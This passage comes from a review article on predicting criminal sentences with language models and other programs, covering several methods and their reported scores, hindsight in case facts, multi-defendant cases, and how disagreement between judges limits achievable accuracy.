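The last row is almost six points below the published score of 44.29%. One pass through about 65,700 training cases in batches of 256 takes about 257 steps, so these runs cover little more than half of the training. Chen and colleagues don't explain why they stop there. The full method may well have improved over the remaining steps, although it gained nothing between steps 120 and 140 and its macro-F1 fell from 26.12% at step 80 to 24.44% at step 140. The table shows that both parts helped up to the halfway point, but not how much of the final score depends on them.

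The factor reward also depends on a rating about which experts disagree. Three legal experts rated the factor lists for 200 cases, and the correlation between their scores was 0.637, where 1 would be perfect agreement. This means one expert's scores accounted for only about 41% of the variation in another's. Qwen3-32B had a correlation of 0.587 with the experts' combined score, DeepSeek-V3 had 0.451 and GPT-4o had 0.324. A combined score is easier to match than one expert's because it evens out individual quirks, so comparing 0.587 with 0.637 makes Qwen3-32B look slightly better than it should. Qwen3-32B is also a larger relative of the model it was rating.

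### Writing the rules down

*RLJP* (Zhang, Tian and colleagues, 2025) also brings in legal knowledge, by having a language model write explicit rules. The model reads a statute and three past cases with the same law article and term, then writes what the cases have in common as a rule in first-order logic, a formal notation for statements with "for all", "and" and "not". An invented rule for theft might be: for every defendant, if he secretly took property of relatively large value and he confessed, then Article 264 applies with a term of up to six months.

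Such a rule is often too broad, so the system tests it with questions from cases with very similar facts, some with the outcome in the rule and some with a different one. The rule's score is the share of correct answers. GPT-4o then reviews the right and wrong answers and suggests what to keep or change. Each revision starts from the best version so far rather than the latest. For a new case, BERT shortlists likely outcomes and a version of Llama 3 checks the rules for each.

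This method predicted 54.72% of prison terms correctly on CAIL2018 and 48.50% on CJO22. Its macro-F1 was 48.45% and 49.18%, so it also handled the rarer sentence lengths much better than the other methods did. These figures are well above MSR2's, but they aren't directly comparable, because Zhang and colleagues drew their own random selection of cases and Chen and colleagues didn't include the method in their comparison. In Zhang and colleagues' test, BERT scored 40.00% on CAIL2018, so this method improved on BERT by almost 15 points, compared with under four for MSR2.

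Refining the rules accounts for nearly all of that improvement. With unrefined rules, accuracy was 39.74%, about the same as BERT's. It was 20.81% when the system always revised the latest version of a rule, which suggests that repeated revision can fit a rule too closely to a few cases. Without the shortlist it was 17.45%, probably because each rule for a prison term belongs to a particular law article and the model had to search the rules for many articles. The paper gives the full method's accuracy on law articles as 88.12% in one table and 91.27% in another, which suggests that its figures need checking.

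The rules worked less well on long cases. Among the longest 5%, accuracy on prison terms was 35.14% on CAIL2018 and 31.70% on CJO22.

### The problem of long case facts

Language models generally handle long texts poorly. BERT can read at most 512 tokens (words or pieces of words), as *How Does NLP Benefit Legal System* (2020) points out, and many judgments are longer. Case descriptions in MultiLJP, a Chinese collection of cases with several defendants, average about 3,000 characters and run up to 98,688. BERT's limit exists partly because attention compares every token with every other, so a text twice as long takes four times the computation. Lawformer reduces the computation by comparing most tokens only with their neighbours. Newer models accept much longer texts, but the computation still grows with length, and the models may miss the few facts that affect the prison sentence.

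*ZipLJP* (Lou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shortens the facts of a case by comparing them with the law. It turns each sentence of the facts, and each provision of the criminal code that defines an offence, into a list of numbers, then keeps the 20% of sentences most similar to a provision. A fine-tuned language model reads these sentences and fills in the law article, the charge and the number of months in a fixed closing sentence.

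On CAIL2018, Lou and colleagues' method scored 63.9% on prison terms, the highest on that collection among these studies. The paper presents this as a 68.6% improvement on ADAPT's 37.9%, but that figure and most of the other methods' scores are identical to those Deng and colleagues published in 2024. Four other language models that Lou and colleagues fine-tuned themselves, without shortening the text, scored between 55.6% and 59.1%. Compressing the text raised accuracy for two of them and lowered it for the other two, by at most 2.7 points. Most of the apparent gain over ADAPT was therefore present without compression, perhaps because the test cases, the bands or the training differed from Deng and colleagues'.

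The average CAIL2018 case is about 440 characters long, so compression has little to remove. It could also discard details that affect the prison term. Compensating the victim, for example, may take a year off the term, but a sentence describing it doesn't resemble any provision that defines a crime. In both of the paper's worked examples, the predicted term was longer than the court's, at eight months instead of five and twelve months instead of eight.

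Much of the same team tested long cases more thoroughly in *Less is More* (Lou, Wang and colleagues, 2026). A small classifier first picks the three most relevant provisions, and the program compares each sentence with these and with the official interpretations of them. Instead of always keeping 20%, it chooses a cut-off for each case by maximising

share below × share above × (average relevance above − average relevance below)²

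If three of ten sentences have a relevance of 0.9 and seven have 0.3, a cut-off between the two groups gives a between-group variance of 0.7 × 0.3 × 0.6² = 0.076. A cut-off that grouped one of the three relevant sentences with the other seven would give 0.044. The program chooses the cut-off with the higher variance, so it keeps all three.

On the long MultiLJP cases, compression raised Qwen2-7B's score on prison terms from 54.8% to 64.5% and halved the time for one training pass, from 5.1 hours to 2.5. The real gain was about ten points, although the 32.0% that the earlier paper listed for the uncompressed model would put it above thirty. Some other numbers are unreliable. The macro-F1 for the compressed Qwen2-7B is 44.2% in one table and 55.0% in another, and the MultiLJP scores for LADAN and NeurJudge are the ones Deng and colleagues reported for CAIL2018. Lou and colleagues acknowledge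 that compression brings little benefit on short texts.

### From old cases to newer ones

Models that learned from CAIL2018 mostly did worse on the later cases in CJO22. Scores fell by 8.9 points for the word-count model, 8.8 for BERT, 6.8 for RoBERTa and 4.2 for the fine-tuned Qwen3-8B. They fell by 1.9 points for MSR2 and only 0.8 for the unadapted Qwen3-235B.

Text length explains part of this. The average text in CJO22 has about 1,170 words, against 316 in CAIL2018, so BERT can't process most of a typical case. But models based on word counts have no length limit, and their performance fell just as far. More likely, these programs had learned what was typical of CAIL2018, such as its mix of offences, its style and the sentences courts gave at the time. China also revised its sentencing guidelines in 2021, after the CAIL2018 cases and before the CJO22 ones. An unadapted model hasn't been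 trained on these patterns, and MSR2 can look up rules. Qwen3's pre-training data may also have included some of the CJO22 judgments.

*VERDICT* includes a stricter test on judgments dated after 1 January 2025, when its language models had already been trained. Its method imitates a panel of judges with five programs. One extracts the facts, another finds statutes, and a third, a fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, drafts the judgment. A fourth, the supervisor, checks the draft against a growing store of lessons from earlier cases and can send it back. The fifth, the presiding judge, makes the final decision. The method scored 45.68% on prison terms, compared with 35.38% for DeepSeek-V3 with access to the statutes. The store of lessons contributed about one point.

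In this test the older networks were more accurate on the new cases than on CAIL2018. NeurJudge's accuracy, for example, rose from 37.44% to 42.87%, though its macro-F1 fell from 31.94% to 25.14%. TopJudge and LADAN changed in the same way. This would happen if the 2025 judgments contained more cases in the common sentence bands, where these models do best.

### How strong were the models?

Nearly all the trained methods here start from small models, with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Chen and colleagues say they lacked the resources to train a larger model and expect that one would do better. The strongest models these studies tested on prison terms are Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-4, all from 2025 or earlier.

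The results vary widely. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 60.8% on MultiLJP without fine-tuning, and 65.1% with Lou and colleagues' compressed text. Its predecessor, DeepSeek-V3, scored 35.38% on the 2025 judgments. The test sets differ too much to tell how much of the gap is due to the newer model.

*The Cases LJP Never Sees* (2026) tested stronger models (GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen3.6-Max) between February and April 2026, but on decisions about whether to prosecute. The published scores for prison terms come mostly from small or older models, so they don't show how well the best models can predict sentences, particularly if those models could search the provincial guidelines and precedents that helped an 8-billion-parameter model.

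## What do the case facts leave out?

Even a stronger language model can only work with the text it receives. Most models so far use the facts section of a finished judgment, which the court wrote while or after choosing the sentence. That text can hint at the prison term in ways that no pre-trial document would, but it also omits much of what determined the term.

*JudgmentLens* (2026), a study of software that helps people understand complex judgments, describes a Chinese theft case that shows how much the facts can change during a trial. Prosecutors accused a man, R, of stealing 50 jin (25 kilograms) of dried mutton, valued at RMB 1,150, and RMB 4,000 in cash, among other things. The court left out the cash because no evidence supported it. It also rejected the claimed weight of the mutton and counted only the RMB 400 that the meat had fetched on resale. The prosecution's total for these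 items was therefore RMB 5,150, and the court's was RMB 400. R was sentenced to five years and three months, and his lookout received a suspended term of one year and seven months. A program given the indictment would have started from a much larger sum than one given the judgment.

### Facts written with hindsight

*MultiJustice* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2025), a collection of 20,000 Chinese cases, includes one about a man who stole 2,140 yuan. Police arrested him in October 2019, but the facts also mention that he signed a plea agreement in March 2020, that he didn't dispute the facts at trial, and that the evidence was sufficient. A lawyer who met him in October wouldn't have known any of this. Some facts sections even name the charge, which the researchers blanked out so that a model couldn't copy it.

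In 2023, Masha Medvedeva and Pauline McBride argued that most research on judgment prediction relies on inputs that its intended users don't have. They said a program should instead use whatever the court or the parties have at the time of the prediction, such as the complaint, the defence and the evidence. Researchers can rarely do this. *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction* (2026), a study of British employment tribunals, points out that courts seldom give them access to claim forms and case files.

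The usual compromise is to keep the facts section and drop the court's legal reasoning. *Swiss-Judgment-Prediction* (2021) does this because a prediction made after the reasoning is finished comes too late to be of much use. Court clerks estimated that the reasoning takes 85% of the time spent drafting a decision and the facts 10%. But in criminal cases they put the facts at 45% and the reasoning at 50%, so even a model limited to the facts could make its prediction only when almost half the drafting is done.

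### How much the hindsight is worth

Measuring the effect requires two descriptions of the same cases, one written before the decision and one after. The European Court of Human Rights publishes both. When it sends an application to the government concerned, often years before the judgment, it publishes a summary of the applicant's account and its questions to the government. In *Automatic Judgement Forecasting for Pending Applications*, Medvedeva, Üstun and colleagues (2021) trained programs to predict whether the court would find a violation, using either the facts in the judgments or these early summaries.

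The table gives the macro-F1 for two of their programs. One is a support vector machine that weighs words and short phrases, and the other is a version of BERT that processes each fact separately and then combines them.

| Year of the test cases | Phrases, from the judgment | Phrases, from the early summary | BERT, from the judgment | BERT, from the early summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.82 | 0.66 |
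| 2017 | 0.78 | 0.65 | 0.84 | 0.66 |
| 2018 | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| 2019 | 0.79 | 0.65 | 0.92 | 0.64 |
| 2020 | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.60 |

For 2019, the BERT-based program was right in 92% of cases when it read the judgments and 65% when it read the early summaries. Always answering "violation" would have been right in 58%. In most years BERT clearly beat the simpler program on the judgments, but the two were about level on the early summaries, so BERT's advantage depended on text that isn't available before the ruling.

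The year 2020 is an exception. Scores on the judgments collapsed, and the researchers looked for a cause without finding one.

The facts in a judgment are slightly longer than the early summary, so the researchers cut them to the same length. The phrase-based program did about as well as before, scoring 0.83 for 2019 and 0.77 for 2018. The researchers conclude that the ruling affects how the court words the facts. But the judgment also includes the government's side and the results of the court's investigation, which the early summary lacks. *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction* also notes that a lower score on early documents may reflect missing information as well as missing hints about the ruling, and the experiment can't separate the two. This makes little difference to a lawyer, because a score measured on judgments is too optimistic either way.

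That test concerned a yes-or-no question about human rights, and only a rough comparison exists for prison terms. The Deep Gating Network, which used the prosecution's accusation, had an S score on total terms about 2.5 points lower than the best entry in the 2018 competition, which used the court's version of the facts. The cases and models were different, so the gap doesn't measure how much hindsight helps, but it doesn't suggest a loss as large as the one in the human rights cases.

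### Predicting the facts first

In *Legal Fact Prediction*, Liu, Tong and colleagues (2024) tried to replace the judge's findings of fact with information available earlier in the case. They extracted the plaintiff's claims, each side's evidence, the judge's findings and the ruling from 657 Chinese civil judgments on matters such as unpaid wages, leases and inheritance. A language model then predicted whether the court would support each claim fully, partly or not at all.

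The model predicted the ruling in three ways. The first used the judge's facts, and the second used only the claims and the list of evidence. In the third, the model first generated the facts that the judge would probably find, then predicted the ruling from those facts and the evidence.

| Model | Evidence only | Predicted facts | Judge's facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 50.67% | 51.47% | 55.77% |
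| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 50.80% | 52.58% | 56.44% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 45.09% | 48.10% | 49.45% |
| Llama3.1-Chinese-8B | 40.31% | 40.49% | 40.18% |
| Average | 46.72% | 48.16% | 50.46% |

Without the judge's facts, the models' scores fell by an average of 3.74 points, a relative drop of 7.42%. Predicting the facts first recovered 1.44 of those points, or 38.5% of the loss. The two strongest models lost 5.1 and 5.6 points. The smallest model's score didn't fall, but it was already close to the 38.7% that always answering "fully" would have scored. Two small models that their developers had adapted to legal text did even worse, with about a third of their answers correct.

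Disputed evidence was the main difficulty. With predicted facts, the models were right on 54.4% of claims when only the plaintiff had submitted evidence and 44.1% when both sides had. The order in which the evidence was listed also affected their predictions. Claude 3.5 predicted that the plaintiff would lose 1.8% of cases when the plaintiff's evidence came last and 18.4% when the defendant's did. Plaintiffs actually lost 17.2%.

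These results may not carry over to sentencing, since the benchmark has no criminal cases and its models date from 2024. The evidence lists also come from the judgments, where courts summarised the evidence after hearing the dispute. That could make the task easier than a real forecast, but the summaries leave out details that a lawyer with the actual documents would have.

### Errors with the prosecution's account

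Chen, Cai and colleagues examined 100 examples from criminal cases to find where their Deep Gating Network made errors in processing the accusation. They sorted the problems into three rough groups but didn't report how many fell into each.

Some descriptions were very long and complicated, especially in gang cases, where the text covers several suspects at once.

The case facts sometimes leave out information that the court had. The main example is that the defendant had reoffended within a fairly short time, which requires a heavier sentence. If the crime alone would bring 12 months, the guidelines' increase of up to 40% for a repeat offence could raise the term to almost 17 months. A model that was not given the earlier conviction would reasonably predict 12. This would count as wrong under the researchers' 20% margin, even though the prediction was consistent with the text.

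The third group involved rare circumstances. For example, someone who injures an attacker through excessive self-defence gets a lighter sentence. A person can understand this by reading the rule, but the network had to learn it from examples, and the training cases contained very few.

More data could help with rare circumstances, but not with facts that are missing from the input. Those facts tend to appear elsewhere in the judgment. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Logic-Guided Multistage Inference for Explainable Multidefendant Judgment Prediction*, point out that confessions and earlier offences come up in the court's reasoning. When they trained a model on the facts of injury cases, 40.5% of its predictions were within 25% of the real term, compared with 47.5% when they trained it on the court's reasoning. Each figure is uncertain by about 14 points either way, so the difference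 could be chance. If the difference is real, researchers have to choose between case facts that omit some sentencing factors and reasoning that the judge wrote to justify the sentence.

### Several defendants, several charges

CAIL2018 contains only cases with one defendant, because Xiao and colleagues thought multiple defendants would make prediction much harder. A model can't simply give everyone in a case the same answer. Wang, Pei and colleagues report that co-defendants in the MultiLJP dataset received different law articles, charges or prison terms in 89.58% of cases.

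Their own collection has 5,000 cases for each combination of one or several defendants and one or several charges. They fine-tuned five models on 4,000 cases of each kind and tested them on 500. The table shows the average logarithmic distance between the predicted and real terms (the quantity the S score uses), multiplied by 100. Lower values are better.

| Cases | MT5 | BERT | RoBERTa | Lawformer | InternLM2 |
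|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One defendant, one charge | 60.7 | 45.8 | 43.3 | 39.5 | 59.3 |
| One defendant, several charges | 62.0 | 51.5 | 49.3 | 46.4 | 54.1 |
| Several defendants, one charge | 79.8 | 53.6 | 51.7 | 48.7 | 61.3 |
| Several defendants, several charges | 68.3 | 56.8 | 57.1 | 58.5 | 56.5 |

Lawformer, the model trained on Chinese legal documents, did best on the simple cases and lost the most accuracy on the hardest. If the logarithm is natural, a distance of 0.395 means it would typically predict about 16 or 36 months for a real term of 24 months, and a distance of 0.585 means about 13 or 44.

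The paper's text cites InternLM2, the largest language model tested, as an example of robustness and reports that its error rose by 2.8, but the table shows that the error fell by 2.8. InternLM2 was also one of the two worst models on simple cases, so it had little accuracy to lose on harder ones.

When predicting prison terms, all five models had more trouble with an extra defendant than with an extra charge, but the reverse was true when they predicted charges. This makes sense if the term depends on who did what, while the charge is often the same for the whole group. However, cases with several defendants and several charges also have longer descriptions and more varied terms, which would make them harder to predict anyway.

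Chinese law distinguishes principals, who play a main part in a group crime, from accomplices, who play a minor or supporting part and get lighter sentences. Zhang, Wang and colleagues built a model around this distinction, using judgments for intentional injury. At first, their program identified a defendant's role correctly 50% of the time, no better than chance. This was probably because the text was the same for every defendant in a case, and nothing in it marked the one in question. Keeping only the sentences that named the defendant raised accuracy to 63%. Replacing the defendant's name with a blank marker throughout raised it to 91%, since the program could then connect the marker with words such as "invited" or "beat".

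A second network predicts the term. It condenses the text into a list of numbers and then adds the predicted role to every number in the list:

combined list = list for the text + role (1 for a principal, 0 for an accomplice)

The best version predicted 50.8% of prison terms to within 25% of the actual term. DeepSeek-V3 reached 45.1% without any training on these cases, while NeurJudge and LADAN, both designed for single defendants, reached 24.3% and 14.8%. But the second network's input includes the court's reasoning, from which the researchers removed only the sentences about roles. That text can still show whether the judge accepted a confession, so 50.8% isn't an estimate of how accurate the model would be before a trial. The model was also less accurate than DeepSeek-V3 on long prison terms.

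Only 31.5% of the judgments in the injury cases covered everyone who took part, because prosecutors may charge some suspects separately. A court sentencing one member of a group may well compare the term with those the others received, but a model given only that judgment lacks this information.

### Following a case from the first hearing

American court records avoid hindsight in a different way, because clerks take notes at each hearing. *From Arraignment to Resolution* uses 2,533 criminal cases from a mid-sized US city, with a total of 19,459 hearings. At each step, the model predicts what will happen next using only what the record contained by then, including the notes, the charges, the bond and the defendant's earlier cases.

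The researchers also tested how well models could predict which of five ways a case would end: prosecutors refused the charges, the court found no probable cause, a trial produced a verdict, the court imposed a sentence with jail time, or it imposed one without. A simple network that used only information from the first hearing, mainly the charges and the defendant's age, race and sex, reached a micro-F1 of 0.486. The main model, which used the whole case history up to the last step, reached 0.570. Part of that gain may come from the better model rather than the extra information.

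An improvement of 0.08 is small for a record that often covers seven or more hearings. Even just before the end of a case, the outcome was still quite uncertain from the notes. The model also predicts only whether a sentence includes jail, not how long the sentence is, which is harder to predict. The researchers deliberately included extra cases with rare outcomes, so the scores might differ on the ordinary mix of cases.

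Some of the uncertainty comes from chance events that no description of the crime would include. In one domestic violence case, the model gave a 99.5% probability that the judge would order the defendant to stay away from the victim. But according to the clerk's note, the court couldn't issue the order because it had received no information about the victim. In a similar case, nobody had brought the defendant to court.

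The notes are unreliable in places. The researchers found entries that clerks had filed under the wrong case, and their program for extracting outcomes misses any event worded unexpectedly.

### What no text records

Most cases in that city end in a plea deal. The clerk writes down that the defendant pleaded guilty, but not what the prosecutor offered, what the defence refused or how strong each side thought its case was. Similarly, the record of the Chinese theft of 2,140 yuan includes a signed agreement but not the sentence that the prosecutors proposed in it, which would probably predict the eight-month term better than anything else in the case.

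Judgments record little about a defendant's demeanour. Chinese judges have to consider remorse, and may assess it partly from how the defendant speaks and behaves in court. The judgment then contains a phrase such as "showed remorse". Two defendants described by the same phrase may have made very different impressions, and one who impressed the judge only slightly may get no such phrase.

The case facts also can't reflect later changes in the law. The Hong Kong drug predictors could detect such changes only from sentences that had already shifted, and most models trained on CAIL2018 did worse on the later CJO22 cases. Chen, Cai and colleagues add that a model trained on old cases may fail on new kinds of crime as they appear. A program that looks up the current statute will have the right sentencing range, but if the range is new, there are no past sentences to show where in it judges will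 settle.

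## How much do judges disagree, and what limit does that set on accuracy?

Even a program that had every fact in the court's file would make errors, because two judges can read the same file and choose different prison terms. Researchers call this inter-judge disparity and measure it in two ways. In experiments, they give many judges the same file and compare the sentences they choose. This shows how far judges disagree about one defendant, but the sentences are hypothetical. In natural experiments, researchers compare judges' average sentences in courts that assign cases at random. These sentences are real, but only one judge sentences each defendant.

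### Fifty judges and the same files

In 1974 the federal judges of the Second Circuit (New York, Connecticut and Vermont) ran an experiment on their own sentencing. *The Second Circuit Sentencing Study* (Partridge and Eldridge, 1974) describes how 50 judges read presentence reports, which probation officers write about defendants before sentencing. Twenty of the reports came from real cases typical of the courts' work, with names and dates changed.

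Sentences for a union official convicted of extortionate lending and tax offences ranged from three years to 20 years plus a $65,000 fine. A bank robber in his early twenties got between five and 18 years. For a theft from an interstate shipment, one judge chose seven and a half years in prison and another chose four years' probation. In 16 of the 20 cases, the judges disagreed on whether the defendant should go to prison. Even without the five harshest and five most lenient sentences in each case, they disagreed in 12.

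The judges knew these sentences had no consequences, and a few were unlawful, which suggests that some judges took less care than usual. But the experiment also removed a source of disagreement, because in real cases different probation officers write the files on similar defendants and may describe the same facts differently. Partridge and Eldridge concluded that the results were a reasonably good approximation of real sentencing. The spread was about as wide among judges with more than five years' experience sentencing familiar offences. Parole would have narrowed the differences in time served but not removed them. The union official could have applied for parole after one year under the most lenient sentence and after six years and eight months under the harshest.

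Little of the disagreement comes from some judges being harsher than others overall. Partridge and Eldridge ranked 50 judges from most severe (1) to most lenient (50) in each of 13 cases. Twenty-nine of them had an average rank within three places of the middle. One judge with an average rank of 27 gave the second-harshest sentence in one case and the most lenient in another. Only two judges were consistently severe, and only one was consistently lenient.

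### What the judges disagreed about

A larger experiment measured how much of the variation came from the case and how much from the judge. In *Sentence Decisionmaking*, Clancy, Bartolomeo and colleagues (1981) analysed the answers of 208 federal judges from across the United States, who each sentenced the same 16 invented offenders. Each description gave only seven facts, such as the offence (bank robbery or fraud), the offender's record and the sum involved.

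Differences between the cases accounted for 45% of the variation in prison time, and the judges' general severity accounted for 21%. The remaining 34% came from interactions, where a judge was severe with some kinds of offender and lenient with others. The largest interaction involved the type of offence, as judges disagreed about how serious fraud was compared with bank robbery. Some of the 34% may also be inconsistency, which can't be separated from the interactions because each judge sentenced each offender only once.

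Judges also had different aims. In the case of a young first-time robber who had acted as an accomplice, 39% mainly wanted to deter other people and 25% mainly wanted to rehabilitate him. Those who chose rehabilitation gave the shortest prison terms, and those who wanted to keep him off the streets gave the longest. The interviewers asked about aims only after the judges had chosen their sentences, so some judges may have named an aim to justify the sentence.

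Clancy and colleagues' figures imply that the sentences for one offender typically differed from that offender's average by more than four years, when the average sentence across all 16 cases was seven years. The judges had only seven facts about each case, far fewer than a real file contains, and more information might have reduced the disagreement. But the judges in the 1974 study had full reports and also disagreed widely.

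### Judges who receive cases at random

If a courthouse assigns cases at random, each judge should receive a similar mix of crimes and defendants over the years, so a lasting difference between the judges' average sentences is probably due to the judges. Hofer, Blackwell and Ruback (1999) made this comparison in *The Effect of the Federal Sentencing Guidelines on Interjudge Sentencing Disparity* to test whether the mandatory federal guidelines of 1987 had made sentences more uniform. Hofer and Blackwell worked for the commission that wrote the guidelines.

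The guidelines give sentence ranges in months in a table of 258 cells. The top of each range can exceed the bottom by no more than 25% or six months, whichever is larger. If the range is 100 to 125 months and the judge stays inside it, a prediction of 112 months will be off by at most 13 months.

Hofer and colleagues found that the guidelines had reduced differences between judges, but they called the success modest and uneven. Some types of case showed no improvement, and some regional differences grew, especially in drug trafficking. Judges could still depart from the recommended range for stated reasons, and lawyers could agree on pleas that ignored the guidelines. The Supreme Court made the guidelines advisory in 2005.

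*Surprising Judge-to-Judge Variations Documented In Federal Sentencing*, by TRAC, a research centre that analyses government records, covers the period after that change. TRAC examined more than 370,000 federal cases completed in fiscal years 2007 to 2011. In many districts, the typical sentence for a given kind of crime differed widely between judges of the same court. TRAC adds in *Equal Justice and Sentencing Practices Among Federal District Court Judges* that differences between judges don't by themselves prove unwarranted disparity, since judges need some discretion to fit the sentence to the case.

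Comparing judges' average sentences understates how much they disagree. Suppose one judge gives robbers six years and fraudsters two, while another gives robbers two and fraudsters six. If they see equal numbers of each, both average four years, but every defendant's sentence would have been four years longer or shorter under the other judge. Hofer and colleagues call the difference in averages the "tip of the iceberg" for this reason.

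In Chinese serious injury cases, actual prison terms varied around the predictions of Jin and colleagues' formula with a standard deviation of about nine months. This is indirect evidence of disagreement between judges, because the variation also reflects facts that the formula lacked.

### The limit for predictions in months

Disagreement between judges limits any program that doesn't know which judge will decide. A simple model splits the logarithm of a sentence into three parts:

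ln(term) = case part + judge part + noise

The case part is what judges would give on average for those facts. The judge part is positive for a severe judge and negative for a lenient one. The noise is whatever makes the same judge decide differently on another day. Without the judge's name, the best a program can do is predict the case part exactly, so the highest R-squared it can reach is

V(case) ÷ (V(case) + V(judge) + V(noise))

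where V is the variance, the average squared distance from the mean. This assumes that cases reach judges at random, that a severe judge is equally severe in every case, and that the program has all the facts the judge has.

As an invented example, let the standard deviations be 0.6 for the case part, 0.2 for the judge part and 0.3 for the noise. A judge one standard deviation more severe than average would then give 44 months where an average judge would give 36. The variances are 0.36, 0.04 and 0.09, so the limit is 0.36 ÷ 0.49, or about 73%. If the program's inputs included the judge's identity, the limit would rise to 0.40 ÷ 0.49, or about 82%.

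The limit also depends on the mix of cases. If the test included only one offence and the standard deviation of the case part fell to 0.3, the limit on R-squared would be only 41% with the same judges. The R-squared of 36% for Cook County may therefore be far below the limit there or close to it.

The experiment by Clancy and colleagues gives a limit from real judges, with sentences measured in years instead of logarithms. Predicting the average sentence for each of the 16 offenders would explain 45% of the variation, and no program could have explained more without knowing which judge set each sentence. Knowing each judge's general severity would raise the limit to 66%, and also knowing how each judge reacts to particular facts, such as the offence or the offender's record, would raise it to about 89%.

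### The limit for bands

For a program that chooses a band, the useful quantity is how often two judges would agree. Take one case and let p₁, p₂ and so on be the shares of judges who would choose each band. The best program without the judge's name picks the most popular band, whose share is m, and is right with probability m. Two judges chosen at random agree with probability

a = p₁² + p₂² + …

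No share is larger than m, so a can't be larger than m. And m² is one of the terms in the sum, so m can't be larger than the square root of a. The same holds on average over many cases:

A ≤ best possible accuracy ≤ √A

If two judges would choose the same sentence band in 50% of cases, the best accuracy a model can reach is between 50% and 71%. The limit is 50% if judges divide equally between two bands in every case, and 70% if seven in ten choose one band and the rest spread evenly over nine others. These percentages are illustrative. The range assumes that judges decide independently on identical facts and that each case goes to one of them at random.

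The 1974 experiment illustrates the rule. All the judges chose prison in four of the cases, and Partridge and Eldridge list every sentence, so we can calculate the share of judges who gave each one. In the table, two sentences count as the same if their prison terms match exactly, regardless of any fines.

| Case | Range of terms | Most common term | Share of judges who chose it | Chance that two judges agree |
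|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extortionate lending | 3 to 20 years | 10 years | 33% | 19% |
| Bank robbery | 5 to 18 years | 10 years | 33% | 18% |
| Heroin sale | 1 to 10 years | 5 years | 50% | 30% |
| False tax returns | 3 months to 3 years | 1 year | 29% | 18% |

A program given an exact description of how these judges sentenced, but not which of them had the case, would have predicted the exact term about 36% of the time.

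More forgiving measures have higher limits. In the bank robbery, only four of the 48 judges chose 12 years, but a prediction of 12 years is within 20% of the sentences chosen by 31 of them (65%). A prediction of 121 months would have had an average S score of about 81, higher than the 78.22 of the best entry in the 2018 Chinese competition. One American case can't be compared with thousands of Chinese ones, but the S score can be high even when judges' sentences differ by more than a decade.

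The rule also gives a minimum for how often judges agree. The best model in Chen and colleagues' comparison was right in 46% of cases without the judge's name, so two judges must agree in at least 21% (0.46 squared). This minimum is too low to show how much models could still improve. To find out, researchers would have to give the same Chinese files to several judges and measure how often the judges choose the same band.

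Published scores can also exceed the limit, because case facts written with hindsight may hint at what that particular judge decided.

### Bail decisions in Harris County

*Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (Manchanda, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared how consistent judges are with themselves and with each other, using bail decisions rather than sentences. It covered 22,361 cases from 2020 to 2025 in Harris County, Texas, which includes Houston. In each case, a magistrate decided whether to release the defendant on a personal bond, which requires no payment in advance, or to demand money. Magistrates refused the personal bond in 82.5% of cases.

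Since no two magistrates decided the same case, the researchers matched similar ones. For each case they took, they found a similar case decided by the same magistrate and another decided by a colleague. They measured similarity by the recorded facts, giving more weight to important ones such as age and type of offence. They drew about 1,000 of these triplets for each pair among 21 magistrates. In similar cases, magistrates agreed with their own decisions 76% of the time and with a colleague's about 55% of the time.

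These figures are hard to interpret because the researchers removed about 18% of the cases before matching. None of the good simple models of the relevant magistrate's decisions could predict these cases. The researchers read 100 of them and traced every one to form errors, charges in other counties or details missing from the data. But removing cases in which magistrates depart from their usual pattern makes each magistrate look more self-consistent, so it probably widens the gap between 76% and 55%.

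The 55% agreement rate also can't hold for the full set of cases. Two magistrates who each refuse a personal bond 82.5% of the time must agree in at least 65% of cases, even if they never grant one to the same kind of defendant. So the matched cases must have had a more even mix of grants and refusals.

When there are only two possible outcomes, the upper limit on accuracy is ½(1 + √(2A − 1)), which is lower than √A. Agreement of 55% between magistrates then gives a limit between 55% and 66% for a program that doesn't know which magistrate is deciding. Magistrates' 76% agreement with their own decisions gives a limit between 76% and 86% for a program that does. Both ranges are rough, and they would be higher for identical cases than for similar ones.

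The magistrates followed different patterns. Manchanda and colleagues fitted a small decision tree to each magistrate's decisions, and for 17 of the 21 it matched at least 85% of the decisions left after the removals. A model of one magistrate often predicted another's decisions poorly. The models of Judge 16 were wrong in about 6% of Judge 16's own cases and did much worse on the cases of Judges 1 and 8. For defendants aged 24 or younger, the models of Judges 4 and 9 gave opposite predictions 94% of the time.

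### Should a program know the judge?

Knowing which judge will decide a case can improve a forecast. Zambrano (2025), in *The Judge Variable*, tested this on 18,937 French appeal rulings about which parent a child should live with. French law lists factors for judges to consider in these cases but doesn't rank them. Zambrano trained one general model on the rulings of many judges and a specialist model for each of several judges. The best specialist reached an F1 score of 92.85%, against 82.63% for the general model, even though the general model had 20 to 100 times as much training data.

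The comparison favours the specialist models, because it sets the best of them against a single general model. A judge who nearly always chooses the same parent is also easy to predict. Still, the specialist models did badly on other judges' rulings, which suggests that they had learned individual habits. Zambrano writes that asking judges to decide identical cases has proved impractical, although the Second Circuit judges had volunteered to do so.

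How much knowing the judge helps predict prison terms depends on how judges disagree. If they differ only in general severity, a program needs one number per judge, which it can estimate from a modest number of cases. The 1974 rankings suggest that this correction would have helped little, but the 1981 experiment suggests it could raise R-squared by up to 21 points. Learning how each judge treats each kind of crime takes far more cases, and few judges have sentenced enough people for rare offences. Models trained on CAIL2018 can't learn either kind of difference because the dataset doesn't link cases to judges.

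Whether the program should use the judge's name depends on what the prediction is for. A defendant who already knows which judge will decide the sentence, and is considering a guilty plea, needs to know the most likely sentence from that judge. The more accurate forecast is better for this purpose, even if it reflects a prejudice.

A program used to recommend sentences would recommend severe ones to a severe judge if it had learned that judge's habits, and its accuracy would rise because it reproduced the disparity between judges. A program that isn't given the judge's name would recommend something close to the average, which would at least show the judge how colleagues sentence. But the average may be a sentence that few judges would choose. If half the judges would give probation and half would give four years in prison, a regression might suggest two years.

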